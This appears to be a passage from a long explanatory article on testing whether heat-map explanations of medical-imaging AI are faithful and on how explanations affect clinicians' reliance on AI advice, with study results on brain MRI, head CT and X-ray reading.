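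Even specialists confuse overlays with heat maps. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, uses the term "saliency map", another name for a heat map, for the warm colours that mark where an algorithm detected a lung nodule. If the colours mark the detected nodule, they are an overlay. The two are easy to confuse because some developers train a network only on whole-scan labels and then use its heat map to mark the abnormality. A hospital should ask the maker how the software produces the colours.

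The same review warns that a heat map can match medical expectations without being faithful to how the model made its prediction. The footballer's scan has no visible lesion to outline, so the red patch over the corpus callosum can only be a heat map.

In the table below, a run means one forward pass through the network.

| Method | Output | Cost | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Sensitivity of the score to each voxel | One run and one backward pass | Quick check by developers |
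| SmoothGrad | Smoother map of sensitivity | About 20 times the plain gradient | First choice for structural brain MRI |
| Integrated gradients | Contributions compared with a baseline scan | One run and one backward pass per step | Saturated scores, if a sensible baseline exists |
| Grad-CAM | Coarse map of regions that raised the score | About the same as the plain gradient | Large findings, not small lesions |
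| LRP | The score divided among the voxels | About the same as the plain gradient | Research with rules already tested on brain scans |
| Occlusion | Fall in the score when a region is hidden | One run per region, often thousands | Testing whether a particular region matters |
| 3D ReX | Small region that is enough for the same answer | Many runs, repeated with new cuts | Tools whose internals are not available |
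| Concept vectors | Share of scans in which a named sign raises the score | Collecting example scans | Checking whether a model uses a known sign |
| Similar cases | Matching or influential training scans | Access to the training scans, sometimes a new network | Comparing a patient with well-diagnosed earlier ones |
| Built-in reasons | Attention weights, text or intermediate maps | Designing and training a new network | New models, with the reasons tested separately |
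| Localisation overlay | Outline of the suspected abnormality | Expert outlines for training, then one run | Checking a reported bleed on the scan |

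## Testing whether an explanation is correct

A red patch on the corpus callosum doesn't show that the footballer's heat map is correct, even though researchers expect concussion to affect nerve fibres there. The network may have based its prediction on which scanner took the image, and the explanation method may have coloured the corpus callosum only because it has sharp edges.

A correct heat map can also look wrong. If the network bases its prediction on faint noise outside the head that identifies the scanner, an accurate map will be brightest there. A team doctor would probably blame the map, although the fault is in the network.

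Siegel and colleagues point out that unless researchers know what a model relied on, they can't tell a wrong explanation from a correct explanation of a model that uses a shortcut. Many researchers have nevertheless judged explanations by how they look. In *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019) describe earlier Alzheimer's studies in which the teams saw the hippocampus and other areas known to be involved in the disease in their heat maps, but did not measure how well the maps matched those areas.

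### Tests with a known answer

Siegel and colleagues tested explanation methods on about 45,000 brain MRI scans from the UK Biobank, using tasks in which they knew where the useful information was. They created these tasks by changing what the network had to predict, without altering the scans. Some earlier teams had drawn artificial lesions on scans, but a network may respond differently to a drawing than to real tissue.

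Having a network estimate the volume of the hippocampus would not have worked as a test, because the sizes of brain regions vary together. People with large brains tend to have a large hippocampus, and ageing shrinks the hippocampus while it enlarges the ventricles. A network could therefore estimate the volume of the hippocampus from the ventricles, and nobody would know whether a heat map that highlighted the ventricles was right.

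To break this link, the researchers took 99 measurements of deep brain structures, or 444 of the cortex, and left out those of the target region. They used principal component analysis to find patterns in which many of the remaining measurements rise and fall together. They then predicted the target measurement from these patterns and subtracted the prediction from the real value. If the patterns predict that a person's hippocampus is 4.0 cubic centimetres and it actually measures 4.3, the network has to predict the difference of 0.3.

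The team checked the result by training new networks on scans with the target region blanked out. A network trained on whole scans explained 74% of the variation in the corrected brightness of the pallidum, a small structure deep in the brain, but one trained on scans without the pallidum explained none. For the other nine targets, the figure without the region was between 0 and 4%, except for the brain stem, where it was 31%.

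The researchers also blanked out a margin around each region, which the paper gives as 20 mm in one place and 2 mm in another. If the margin was 20 mm, the check shows only that the information lies within 20 mm of the region.

The tests had four stages, each closer to real medical use:

1. The network predicted one of ten corrected measurements, such as the volume of the caudate or the thickness of one fold of the cortex.
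2. It detected an "artificial disease" that affected two regions at once. In one version, "patients" were people with a large area in one fold of the cortex and a small caudate.
3. It predicted the total volume of white matter lesions, which are bright spots on MRI linked to stroke and dementia. Each person's lesions were in different places, and separate software had already outlined them.
4. It estimated the person's age.

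The networks learned some tasks much better than others. Their predictions accounted for 93% of the variation in lesion volume, but only 27% of the variation in the thickness of one fold of the cortex. They were 83% and 80% accurate on the artificial diseases, compared with the 75% accuracy that labeling everyone healthy would have achieved.

No single brain region is the correct one for estimating age, so at that stage the researchers compared the 17 highest-ranked of 101 regions in each heat map with 17 regions that earlier research had linked to ageing. A random choice of 17 regions would match about three. The researchers acknowledge that this checks only whether the map is plausible.

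### Three ways to score a heat map

The main score was relevance mass accuracy, the share of all the attribution in a heat map that falls inside the correct region:

relevance mass accuracy = attribution inside the region / total attribution

Suppose a network predicts the corrected volume of the hippocampus. If the heat map gives 60 units of attribution to the hippocampus, 30 to the ventricles and 10 to the brain stem, its relevance mass accuracy is 60 / 100 = 0.6. If the hippocampus gets only 10 of the 100 units, the score falls to 0.1.

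The researchers also recorded a hit if the correct region was among the three highest-ranked in the map. Choosing three of the 101 regions at random would produce a hit about 3% of the time. They counted a map as a false positive if any spot more than 2 cm from the correct region was brighter than 99% of the voxels within 2 cm of that region.

### What the tests found

The supplement gives hits and false positives for eight of the ten measurements. The figures for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are ranges, from the best to the worst of four common sets of rules.

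| Target | Grad-CAM hits | SmoothGrad hits | LRP false positives | SmoothGrad false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 71% | 99% | 11–45% | 1% |
| Putamen, brightness | 0% | 99% | 26–48% | 1% |
| Caudate, volume | 84% | 100% | 29–59% | 0% |
| Hippocampus, volume | 6% | 99% | 41–72% | 0% |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0% | 99% | 86–99% | 4% |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 14% | 100% | 63–86% | 22% |
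| Orbital gyrus, area | 68% | 99% | 23–35% | 5% |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 61% | 99% | 8–22% | 2% |

Grad-CAM found the correct region 38% of the time on average, and never for two of the eight targets. Taking its maps from an earlier group of layers raised the hit rate for the hippocampus from 6% to 65% but lowered it for the caudate from 84% to 8%. A researcher studying a real disease would have no way of knowing which layer to trust.

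LRP's false positives often covered large areas on both sides of the brain, which a doctor could easily mistake for a widespread effect of disease. SmoothGrad had by far the fewest false positives, although more than a fifth of its maps for the postcentral gyrus still contained one. Its relevance mass accuracy was also significantly higher than that of Grad-CAM or any version of LRP. The team found the same pattern when they repeated the tests with a different network design.

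The ranking reversed when the researchers tested the methods on 7,769 ordinary photographs, treating the outlined objects as the correct regions. LRP and Grad-CAM scored well, and SmoothGrad scored lower. The outlines are an imperfect standard, because a network may recognise a boat partly by the water around it. Even so, the reversal is good evidence that a method's success on photographs doesn't carry over to brain scans.

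Siegel and colleagues suspect the rules chosen for photographs are at fault, rather than LRP itself. Multiplying each voxel's gradient by its brightness, which is equivalent to using LRP's most basic rule in every layer, worked well in their tests. Some of the rules for photographs discard or play down negative contributions, which may help to outline an object but can distort the explanation of a measurement. Unusually bright or dark voxels may also inflate the result. They recommend treating standard LRP as provisional until someone develops rules for brain scans.

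The study covered only two kinds of structural MRI and two convolutional network designs. It did not include diffusion MRI, functional MRI or CT, so SmoothGrad still needs testing before anyone relies on it for the footballer's scan or for a tool that flags bleeding. SmoothGrad was also less precise at outlining one person's scattered lesions than at finding a single structure. The University of Tübingen's three-year project *Validating Explainable AI in Clinical Neuroimaging*, which began in January 2026, will extend this kind of test to more network designs and clinical patterns.

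Researchers still use Grad-CAM. *Multi-class classification of brain tumor using a ResNet101 backbone* (Reddy, Jha and colleagues, 2026) uses it with SHAP to explain a network that classifies brain tumours. Grad-CAM may work better for a large tumour than for the thickness of one fold of the cortex, but that would need to be tested separately.

### Cheaper checks

Few developers have 45,000 scans, but even with a single model they can rule out many bad explanations.

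One check is to replace the network's trained numbers with random ones and make the heat map again. This erases anything learned about concussion, so if the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network had learned. Passing this check proves little, because both maps can be wrong even if they look completely different.

A similar check compares a heat map with the output of a simple filter that marks edges and uses no network. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, did this with photographs and found that most of the heat-map methods gave pictures similar to the filter's. If an edge filter can reproduce the footballer's heat map, the map is weak evidence about the network.

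Developers can also hide the highlighted region and see how the prediction changes. Suppose the network gives the footballer's scan a score of 0.80. Hiding the voxels in the brightest 1% of the heat map lowers the score to 0.45, but hiding random patches of the same size lowers it only to 0.75 on average. This suggests that the highlighted voxels affect the network's prediction. If random patches had the same effect, the holes themselves would probably be causing the drop. The comparison is fairer if the random patches are also inside the brain and as bright on the scan as the highlighted region.

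Retraining a network shows whether its explanation depends on chance. Two networks trained on the same scans can be equally accurate but give different heat maps. Each map may correctly describe its own network, but neither supports a general claim about which regions concussion affects. Clark and colleagues trained 25 networks for each version of their experiment, which kept one unusual network from skewing the result. A study of 77 athletes can do the same, leaving out a few different athletes each time.

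Finally, developers can compare several explanation methods. Siegel and colleagues trained a network to estimate age from MRI and applied it to 142 people with multiple sclerosis and a matched healthy group. The disease often enlarges the ventricles, as ageing does. According to LRP, Grad-CAM and a third method, the area around the ventricles raised the age estimate more in patients than in healthy people, but according to SmoothGrad and two others, it mattered less in patients.

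If LRP is right, the network treated the disease as ageing, whereas if SmoothGrad is right, it had learned to discount the disease. The methods disagreed in the same way when the researchers retrained the network from a different random start, so the disagreement was not specific to one training run.

Methods can also disagree because some measure sensitivity and others measure contributions. That probably doesn't explain the disagreement here, because SmoothGrad, which measures sensitivity, agreed with two methods that measure contributions.

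Agreement between methods doesn't prove that their explanations are correct either. A researcher who tried only LRP and Grad-CAM on these patients would have found that the two agreed, although both did badly in the tests with known answers. *Signal or noise?* (2026), a study of attribution methods on electrical recordings of the heart, recommends using these methods cautiously and designing checks for each task.

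### A report card for explanations

Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have proposed a standard way to report such checks. The card that Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Evaluating Explainability* first lists the explanation method, its intended users and task, its known failures and how the developers tested it. It then reports four criteria, shown here with examples for the footballer's scan:

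| Criterion | Question | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the heat map stay similar if the footballer moves slightly? | Rotate the scan or add noise, and compare the maps |
| Plausibility | Does it highlight the places an expert would? | Measure its overlap with an expert's outline |
| Fidelity | Did the network use the highlighted region? | Hide the region and run the network again |
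| Usefulness | Do doctors make better decisions with the map? | Compare their decisions with and without it |

Fidelity means faithfulness. To demonstrate the card, the researchers used 150 artificial breast X-rays, half of which had one lesion in a known place. They compared two methods related to Grad-CAM. Ablation CAM removes parts of the network one at a time to see how the prediction changes, while Eigen CAM finds the main pattern in the network's feature maps. Changing the radiation dose or rotating the image noticeably altered the heat maps, but the network's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation CAM's heat maps matched the lesions much better than Eigen CAM's.

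Lago and colleagues consider consistency the first step in evaluating an explanation. It can't be the only step, because a method that coloured the centre of every brain would be perfectly consistent. A low plausibility score could mean that either the map or the network is wrong. The plausibility test can't be used for concussion, because it needs an outline that no expert can draw.

The demonstration covered the first three criteria but not usefulness, which requires a study with doctors. The card is a proposal meant to start a discussion, not an FDA requirement. The card would be most informative if developers reported all four results separately, because a single combined score could hide that a plausible map is unfaithful.

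### Important inputs that show no sign of injury

Even a faithful explanation can mislead a reader about the injury. Suppose a scanner drifts, so its readings are too high on some days. Reading A comes from the corpus callosum and reflects both the injury and the drift. Reading B comes from tissue that the injury doesn't affect, so it reflects only the drift.

| Athlete | Injury effect | Drift | Reading A | Reading B | A − B |
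|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concussed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Concussed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Uninjured | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Uninjured | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reading B averages 1 in both groups, so by itself it doesn't help identify concussion. Reading A is more useful, but one uninjured athlete has a higher value than one of the concussed athletes. Subtracting B from A removes the drift and sorts all four athletes correctly. Statisticians call an input like B a suppressor.

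The best model here is the linear formula A − B, which anyone can follow. Its weights are +1 and −1, so the two readings look equally important. For the athlete in the top row, SHAP would give A a contribution of +1.5 and B −1 if it treated the readings as independent. Even though the model is interpretable, a reader could easily conclude that concussion lowers reading B and start looking for damage in healthy tissue.

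Deletion tests don't detect this problem either. If a developer replaces B with its average and marks any score above 0.5 as concussed, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Replacing A has the same effect. Clark and colleagues therefore object that such tests rate explanation methods more highly for highlighting suppressors, and consider the tests unsuitable for judging whether a method can find shortcuts.

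Highlighting B is an error only if the explanation is meant to show where the injury is. The model does use B, so the explanation is faithful to the model, and a developer who removed B would make the model worse.

Developers can look for suppressors by comparing each important input between injured and uninjured people. An input that matters to the model but doesn't differ between the groups may be a suppressor. Mean diffusivity fits this description in Ly and colleagues' model of university athletes, but the study included only 29 concussed athletes and could have missed a real difference.

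Suppressors also complicate the tests with known answers. To predict how far a hippocampus departs from the size that the rest of the brain suggests, a network also needs information from the rest of the brain. Blanking out the hippocampus showed that the other regions were useless by themselves, but a suppressor is also useless by itself. Some of LRP's false positives could therefore correctly show what the network used.

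Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They argue that explanations in medicine should prioritize regions directly related to the target, and that suppressors are a more technical matter. That is reasonable for a researcher looking for signs of disease, but their scores therefore measure whether an explanation finds the right anatomy, not whether it describes everything the network used. Testing networks on the target region alone would show how much the other regions contribute.

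### Shortcuts in brain-injury data

Unlike a suppressor, a shortcut predicts the label in the training data, but for reasons unrelated to the injury. In brain-injury studies, the scanner, the hospital or head motion can be a shortcut. Athletes with headaches may find it harder to lie still, so a network could learn to recognise the blur caused by movement instead of signs of injury. Siegel and colleagues cite a study showing that even subtle head motion biases automatic measurements of brain anatomy.

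Preparing the scans can also create a shortcut. Researchers often use software to remove the skull from the image before training, and *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification* found that this step can mislead a network.

Developers often hope that heat maps will expose such problems. Clark and colleagues tested whether they do, using 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They trained one group of networks on pictures in which a faint logo appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a useful shortcut. For a second group, the logo appeared on half of each and was useless. A third group trained on pictures without logos.

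The networks in the first version learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on new pictures with the same pattern, but 0.79 when the logo was equally common on cats and dogs. The researchers then applied five explanation methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP, to all the networks.

Whenever a picture had a logo, the logo's pixels received about twice the average attribution, however the network had been trained. For each method, whether the logo had been useful or useless during training explained no more than 3% of the variation in the logo's attribution. The logo received even more attribution in networks trained without it. A developer who saw the logo highlighted would suspect a shortcut every time, but only one of the three kinds of network had learned one.

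The methods seemed to respond mainly to bright or sharply outlined features. When the researchers reversed the numbers that represented light and dark, the pictures and the networks' accuracy stayed essentially the same, but some methods gave the logo less attribution instead of more.

A change of scanner is harder to see than a logo because it can alter the contrast of the whole image. In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues darkened half of their animal pictures and lightened half of their vehicle pictures. The networks' AUC was 0.97 with this shortcut and 0.64 when lightness no longer indicated the category. For four of the five methods, the attribution given to lightness depended mainly on how light the test picture was, and hardly at all on whether lightness had been a clue in training.

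These experiments used photographs, one network design and default settings, and they did not include SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. Bright or sharp features also can't explain SmoothGrad's success with single brain regions, because the heat maps moved to the correct region when the target changed, even though the networks all analysed the same kind of scan. White matter lesions, however, are bright, so a method could find them without showing what the network used.

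In both of Clark and colleagues' experiments, changing the test data exposed the shortcut without any explanation method. Developers of a concussion model can look for shortcuts the same way, by testing it on concussed and uninjured athletes scanned on one machine. They can also try to predict the diagnosis from only the scanner's name and a measure of head motion. If those predictions are better than chance, the data contain a shortcut that the model could have learned.

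A list of how much each input contributed to a prediction can expose a shortcut, such as relying on which scanner was used, if the shortcut is recorded as a separate input. A highlighted area on a heat map could have several causes, but it may still suggest something to test.

### Where the 50% figure comes from

Siegel and colleagues write that "up to 50% of model explanations in real-world scenarios" may reflect spurious associations. They cite Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2023), *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease*, which compared heat maps with a map, compiled from 77 earlier studies, of the brain regions Alzheimer's affects.

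A later summary from the same group, *Quantifying Deep Learning Interpretability in Alzheimer's Disease Research* (2025), gives the main figures. The networks learned to separate 250 people with Alzheimer's from 252 healthy people, and the best was 87% accurate. The researchers measured the overlap between each heat map and the reference map with the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × shared area / (area of heat map + area of reference map)

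The best scores were 0.50 for LRP, 0.55 for integrated gradients and 0.54 for a version of Grad-CAM. A linear model's map scored 0.36.

The 50% figure is probably a misreading of these scores. A Dice score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of the explanations or half of the highlighted area is spurious. If a heat map highlights 1,000 voxels, all inside a reference map of 3,000, its Dice score is 2 × 1,000 / (1,000 + 3,000) = 0.5, even though every highlighted voxel is in a region known to be affected.

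Wang and colleagues concluded that all three methods captured the known regions well, but they did not count spurious explanations. Their comparison measured how plausible the explanations were, so it can't show what the networks used. To estimate how often explanations reflect shortcuts, researchers would need many real models whose shortcuts they had already identified by other means.

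## Presenting predictions and explanations to clinicians

A faithful heat map helps the footballer only if it helps the team doctor judge the concussion score. The doctor may say that the map makes them trust the score, and then follow the score even when it is wrong.

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trust, a person's attitude towards a model, from reliance, the model's influence on what that person does. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by comparing a doctor's answers before and after the model's advice. Reliance is appropriate when the doctor follows the advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong.

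Suppose a doctor and a tool each classify 80 of 100 scans correctly, and there are five that both get wrong. They disagree on 30 scans, and each is right on 15 of those. A doctor who always follows the tool gets 80 scans right, and so does one who always ignores it. A doctor who knew when to accept its advice would get 95 right. An explanation that made the doctor more willing to accept the tool's advice, right or wrong, would raise trust and reliance, but accuracy would stay at 80%.

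### What clinicians say they trust

In early 2024, Din and colleagues surveyed 133 UK clinicians about a model that sorts brain MRI scans into normal and abnormal. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *New Survey Explores Radiologist and Neurologist Comfort Level with AI Triage*, 55 were neuroradiologists, 41 were general radiologists and 37 were neurologists. The researchers showed the clinicians heat maps and information about the model's training and performance.

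Health Imaging's *Clinicians want AI to show its work* reports that surveyed clinicians were more likely to trust the model when they had information about how it reached its decisions, especially a heat map. Most wanted it as an assistant, and 71% trusted it in that role. Diagnostic Imaging reports that 58% were also comfortable with the model sorting scans without a radiologist's input. According to AuntMinnieEurope, facts about the model's training and performance also contributed to the clinicians' confidence. The survey measured stated trust, which a heat map might have raised just as much even if it misrepresented how the model reached its decisions.

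Radiologists who already use a tool can be much less enthusiastic. Del Gaizo (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists who read head CT scans remotely for a national US network and had a commercial bleeding detector that put an overlay on the scan. About half (51%) trusted the tool when it agreed with their own reading, but only two (3%) trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression.

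False alarms were the main complaint. Only 18% thought they were rare enough to be acceptable, and a third said the time spent checking them outweighed the tool's benefits. Neuroradiologists were more likely to say this than the others (12 of 23, compared with 10 of 42). Radiologists blamed many false alarms on harmless calcium deposits and streaks in the image. Some asked for the tool to mark suspected bleeds more precisely. Only 11% said the tool saved them time, although 35% thought it made them less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift.

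If radiologists ignored the tool whenever it disagreed with them, it could never correct their mistakes. Other answers suggest that it influenced them more than the 3% figure implies. 31% said frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions, and 32% felt legally vulnerable when they overrode the tool. Only 6% admitted to looking less carefully after the tool had found nothing, but people may not notice that they do this, so researchers have to watch doctors read scans to find out.

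### Reading head CT scans with an overlay

Novak, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation (AI-REACT)*, tested 30 readers from the UK's National Health Service. The group included 15 emergency clinicians, 10 general radiologists and five radiographers, the staff who take the scans. Each reader interpreted 150 head CT scans without AI, then read the same scans after a two-week break with qER, a commercial tool that lists the abnormalities it finds and marks each on the scan with an overlay. For the reference standard, two neuroradiologists decided what each scan showed, and a third settled disagreements. By that standard, 98 of the 150 scans had a critical abnormality, such as bleeding, a skull fracture or signs of a stroke.

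With the tool, the readers' sensitivity for critical abnormalities rose from 82.8% to 89.7%, but their specificity fell from 84.5% to 78.9%. The main outcome was the AUC for any critical abnormality, and it did not change significantly. If 100 of every 1,000 scans were abnormal, the published rates would give these results:

| Per 1,000 scans | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scans found | 83 | 90 |
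| Abnormal scans missed | 17 | 10 |
| False alarms | 140 | 190 |

The tool would therefore help readers find about seven more abnormal scans, but with about 50 more false alarms. That could be worthwhile in an emergency department if a radiologist quickly checks each alarm, because a missed bleed can be fatal. It is less worthwhile where every alarm leads to a night in hospital or a transfer.

Novak and colleagues interpret the overall result as a change in readers' threshold for calling a scan abnormal. The overlay made readers look again at places they might have missed, but readers couldn't reliably dismiss its false marks. They might have achieved something similar without the tool by calling more doubtful scans abnormal.

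The results for bleeding alone were better. The readers' AUC rose from 0.853 to 0.956 and their sensitivity from 84.6% to 91.6%, so the tool seems to have helped them distinguish scans with bleeding from those without. Bleeding was a secondary outcome, but detecting it is the main reason many hospitals buy such tools.

The tool's weaknesses also showed up in the readers' results. Alone, qER detected only 58% of bleeds within the brain tissue and 65% of those in the ventricles, and readers did not detect more of either kind with its help. It also wrongly reported signs of a stroke in 30% of the scans without them, and readers using it wrongly reported such signs more often than they did unaided.

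Everyone read the scans without the tool first, so practice or memory of the scans could explain part of the improvement, as well as the drop in average reading time from 192 to 173 seconds. Giving half of the readers the tool in the first round would have separated these effects from the tool's. About two-thirds of the scans were abnormal, far more than in an ordinary emergency department, which may have made readers more likely to suspect a problem. Qure.ai, which makes the tool, supported the study and employs three of its authors.

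The study also can't show what the overlay contributed, because readers received it together with the list of abnormalities, and either could have changed their minds. A third reading with only the list would have separated the two effects.

Savage, Tanwar and colleagues (2024) reported less favourable results from routine hospital work in *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage*. The study covered 9,954 head CT scans at one centre. Radiologists read 3,716 of them without an AI tool and, a few months later, 6,238 with pop-up alerts for suspected bleeding. The tool was made by the Israeli company Aidoc, according to AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?*

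The radiologists' sensitivity was 98.6% without the alerts and 98.9% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Specificity fell from 99.8% to 99.3%, so false alarms rose from two to seven per 1,000 scans without bleeding. Reports on scans with bleeding took about two and a half hours on average in both periods. Savage and colleagues conclude that their results do not support using AI assistance to detect bleeding.

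The two studies' results may differ because their readers did. The radiologists in the hospital study specialised in brain or emergency imaging and already found nearly every bleed, so the alerts could add little. Most of the readers in AI-REACT were not radiologists and had more room to improve. With the tool, the emergency clinicians' sensitivity for critical abnormalities rose from about 81% to 88%, which Novak and colleagues describe as comparable to that of radiologists working without it.

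The hospital study also has weaknesses. The two periods covered different patients, and the reviewers checked every scan on which the radiologist and the tool disagreed but only some of those on which they agreed. If both missed a bleed, the reviewers might not have seen that scan, so the true sensitivity could be lower than 98.6%.

Other tools may also do better. Novak and colleagues cite an experiment by Buchlak and colleagues in which 32 radiologists read head CT scans with a tool that covers many more findings. Their average AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.79. A hospital therefore needs results for readers like its own as well as for the tool it plans to buy.

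### What a heat map adds to a prediction

To measure the effect of an explanation, researchers have to show doctors the prediction first and the explanation afterwards, or show each to a different group. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues took the first approach with brain MRI in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (2024). They asked 35 neurosurgeons and neurosurgical trainees to decide whether each of 25 brain tumours was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive type, or a lower-grade tumour. For each patient, the doctor gave an answer, then could change it after seeing the model's prediction and again after seeing the explanation, a heat map.

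The researchers took unusual care over the heat map. They compared 16 methods and chose SmoothGrad because it described their model most faithfully.

| Information available | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scan only | 82.5% |
| Scan and prediction | 87.7% |
| Scan, prediction and heat map | 88.5% |
| Model alone | 88.0% |

The model's prediction significantly improved the doctors' accuracy, but the heat map did not. The heat map added 0.8 percentage points, or one more correct answer for every five doctors reading 25 scans each. Even with this help, the doctors were no more accurate than the model alone. Jin and colleagues found that the doctors improved mainly by moving towards the model's answers. The heat map showed which regions mattered but gave no clinical reason that would help a doctor recognise a wrong prediction.

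The doctors' ratings suggest that a plausible heat map is a poor guide to whether the model's prediction is correct. They scored each map from 0 to 10 for agreement with their own judgement. One map for a correct prediction averaged 3.1, while one for a wrong prediction averaged 4.1. A doctor who trusted the model more when its map looked right would have trusted the wrong prediction over the correct one.

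This experiment is the closest to the footballer's case because it used brain MRI, a black-box model and a faithful heat map. However, a tumour is visible on the scan, and doctors know which signs to look for. The team doctor would be even less able to check a heat map of a concussed brain.

### When the advice is wrong

The best-known experiments on explanations used chest X-rays or hospital patients with breathing problems, not brain scans. They can still show how doctors respond to advice, but the size of any effect may differ for head CTs.

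Gaube and colleagues (2023) gave physicians correct advice about chest X-rays, with or without marks on the image to explain it. According to Nicolson and colleagues, the explanations helped non-specialists in the task, but specialists did not improve significantly. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of sleep scoring, describes the group that benefited as less experienced. An emergency doctor reading a head CT at night might benefit in the same way. But because all the advice was correct, anything that persuaded physicians to follow it would have improved their accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether the marks would help a doctor catch an error.

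Prinster and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, into two groups. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice that was correct for six and wrong for two. One group saw boxes around the important parts of the X-ray, which the researchers call a local explanation. The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison, which the researchers call a global explanation, although it also accompanied advice about one patient.

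| Advice | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with a typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the advice was correct, physicians did significantly better with the boxes. When it was wrong, only about a quarter of their answers were right with either explanation, and the small difference between the groups could be chance. Physicians also accepted advice more quickly when it came with boxes, whether or not it was correct. They did not rate that advice as significantly more useful, so asking for their opinion of the explanations would probably not have revealed the effect.

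Across all the X-rays, physicians were right 76% of the time when shown boxes and 71% when shown the typical X-ray. They did better overall with boxes partly because three-quarters of the advice was correct. No group received advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind of explanation was better than none. Three radiologists wrote the explanations to imitate a good AI system, so the results are about how explanations are presented, not how faithfully any method explains a model.

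Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. The clinicians diagnosed the cause of acute respiratory failure, and some received predictions from a model that was systematically wrong about certain patients. Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, list this experiment among those in which explanations did not help people identify incorrect predictions. This result is a good reason not to rely on doctors as a safeguard who will notice when a heat map highlights something irrelevant, as developers often hope they will.

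Wrong advice can mislead experts even when it comes without an explanation. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 40 mammograms, 12 of which came with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced rated only 45.5% correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right.

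### Newer experiments

More recent work mostly confirms that explanations can make people follow advice without making them better at judging it. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) compared several explanation formats on X-rays. Physicians saw one correct and one wrong AI diagnosis with each format, and about half trusted the wrong ones. Heat maps led to the most false diagnoses. The best format combined a box on the image with a written report, but 32% of the diagnoses physicians made with it were wrong and another 20% were partly wrong. Because physicians saw only one wrong example with each format, the ranking could depend heavily on which X-rays the researchers chose.

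Nicolson and colleagues tested a model that explains its predictions with similar past images. Ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's prediction and to 14.3 when they also saw the explanation, but the second improvement was not statistically significant. Appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, which was also not significant. The clinicians became slightly more confident after seeing the explanations but did not report trusting the model more.

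The effect of explanations varied widely between clinicians, which the averages don't show. One clinician agreed with the model on 49% of the images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand predicted which clinicians these would be. Ten participants may have been too few to detect a modest average benefit. The results still suggest that a hospital should let clinicians switch explanations off and should check the effect on more than one or two enthusiastic users.

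A study of written advice shows both sides of the effect clearly. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with help from a language model, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. The researchers looked separately at questions on which the physician and the model disagreed:

| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
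|---|---|---|
| Wrong physicians who accepted correct advice | 34% | 77% |
| Correct physicians who resisted wrong advice | 92% | 35% |

Cited and uncited advice may have differed in other ways, and the task was not imaging. But the figures show that a persuasive explanation helps most when the model is much better than its user, and can do harm when it is not. Suppose these rates applied to the 30 disagreements in the earlier example, where the doctor and the tool were each right in about 15. The doctor would get about 17 right with citations and 19 without. If the tool were instead right in about 25 of the 30, the doctor would get about 21 right with citations and 13 without.

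*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging models. Of the 33 that measured trust directly, 24 found an increase. Of the 34 that measured decisions, 23 reported an improvement. Only six directly tested safety, for example by including wrong predictions on purpose. Two of those found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

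The figure of 23 out of 34 probably overstates the benefit of explanations. Ud Din and colleagues count Jin and colleagues' experiment as a positive result because accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, although nearly all of that gain came from the prediction. Elsewhere in the review, they correctly say that the heat map added no significant improvement. They also rate about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias, often because fewer than ten clinicians took part.

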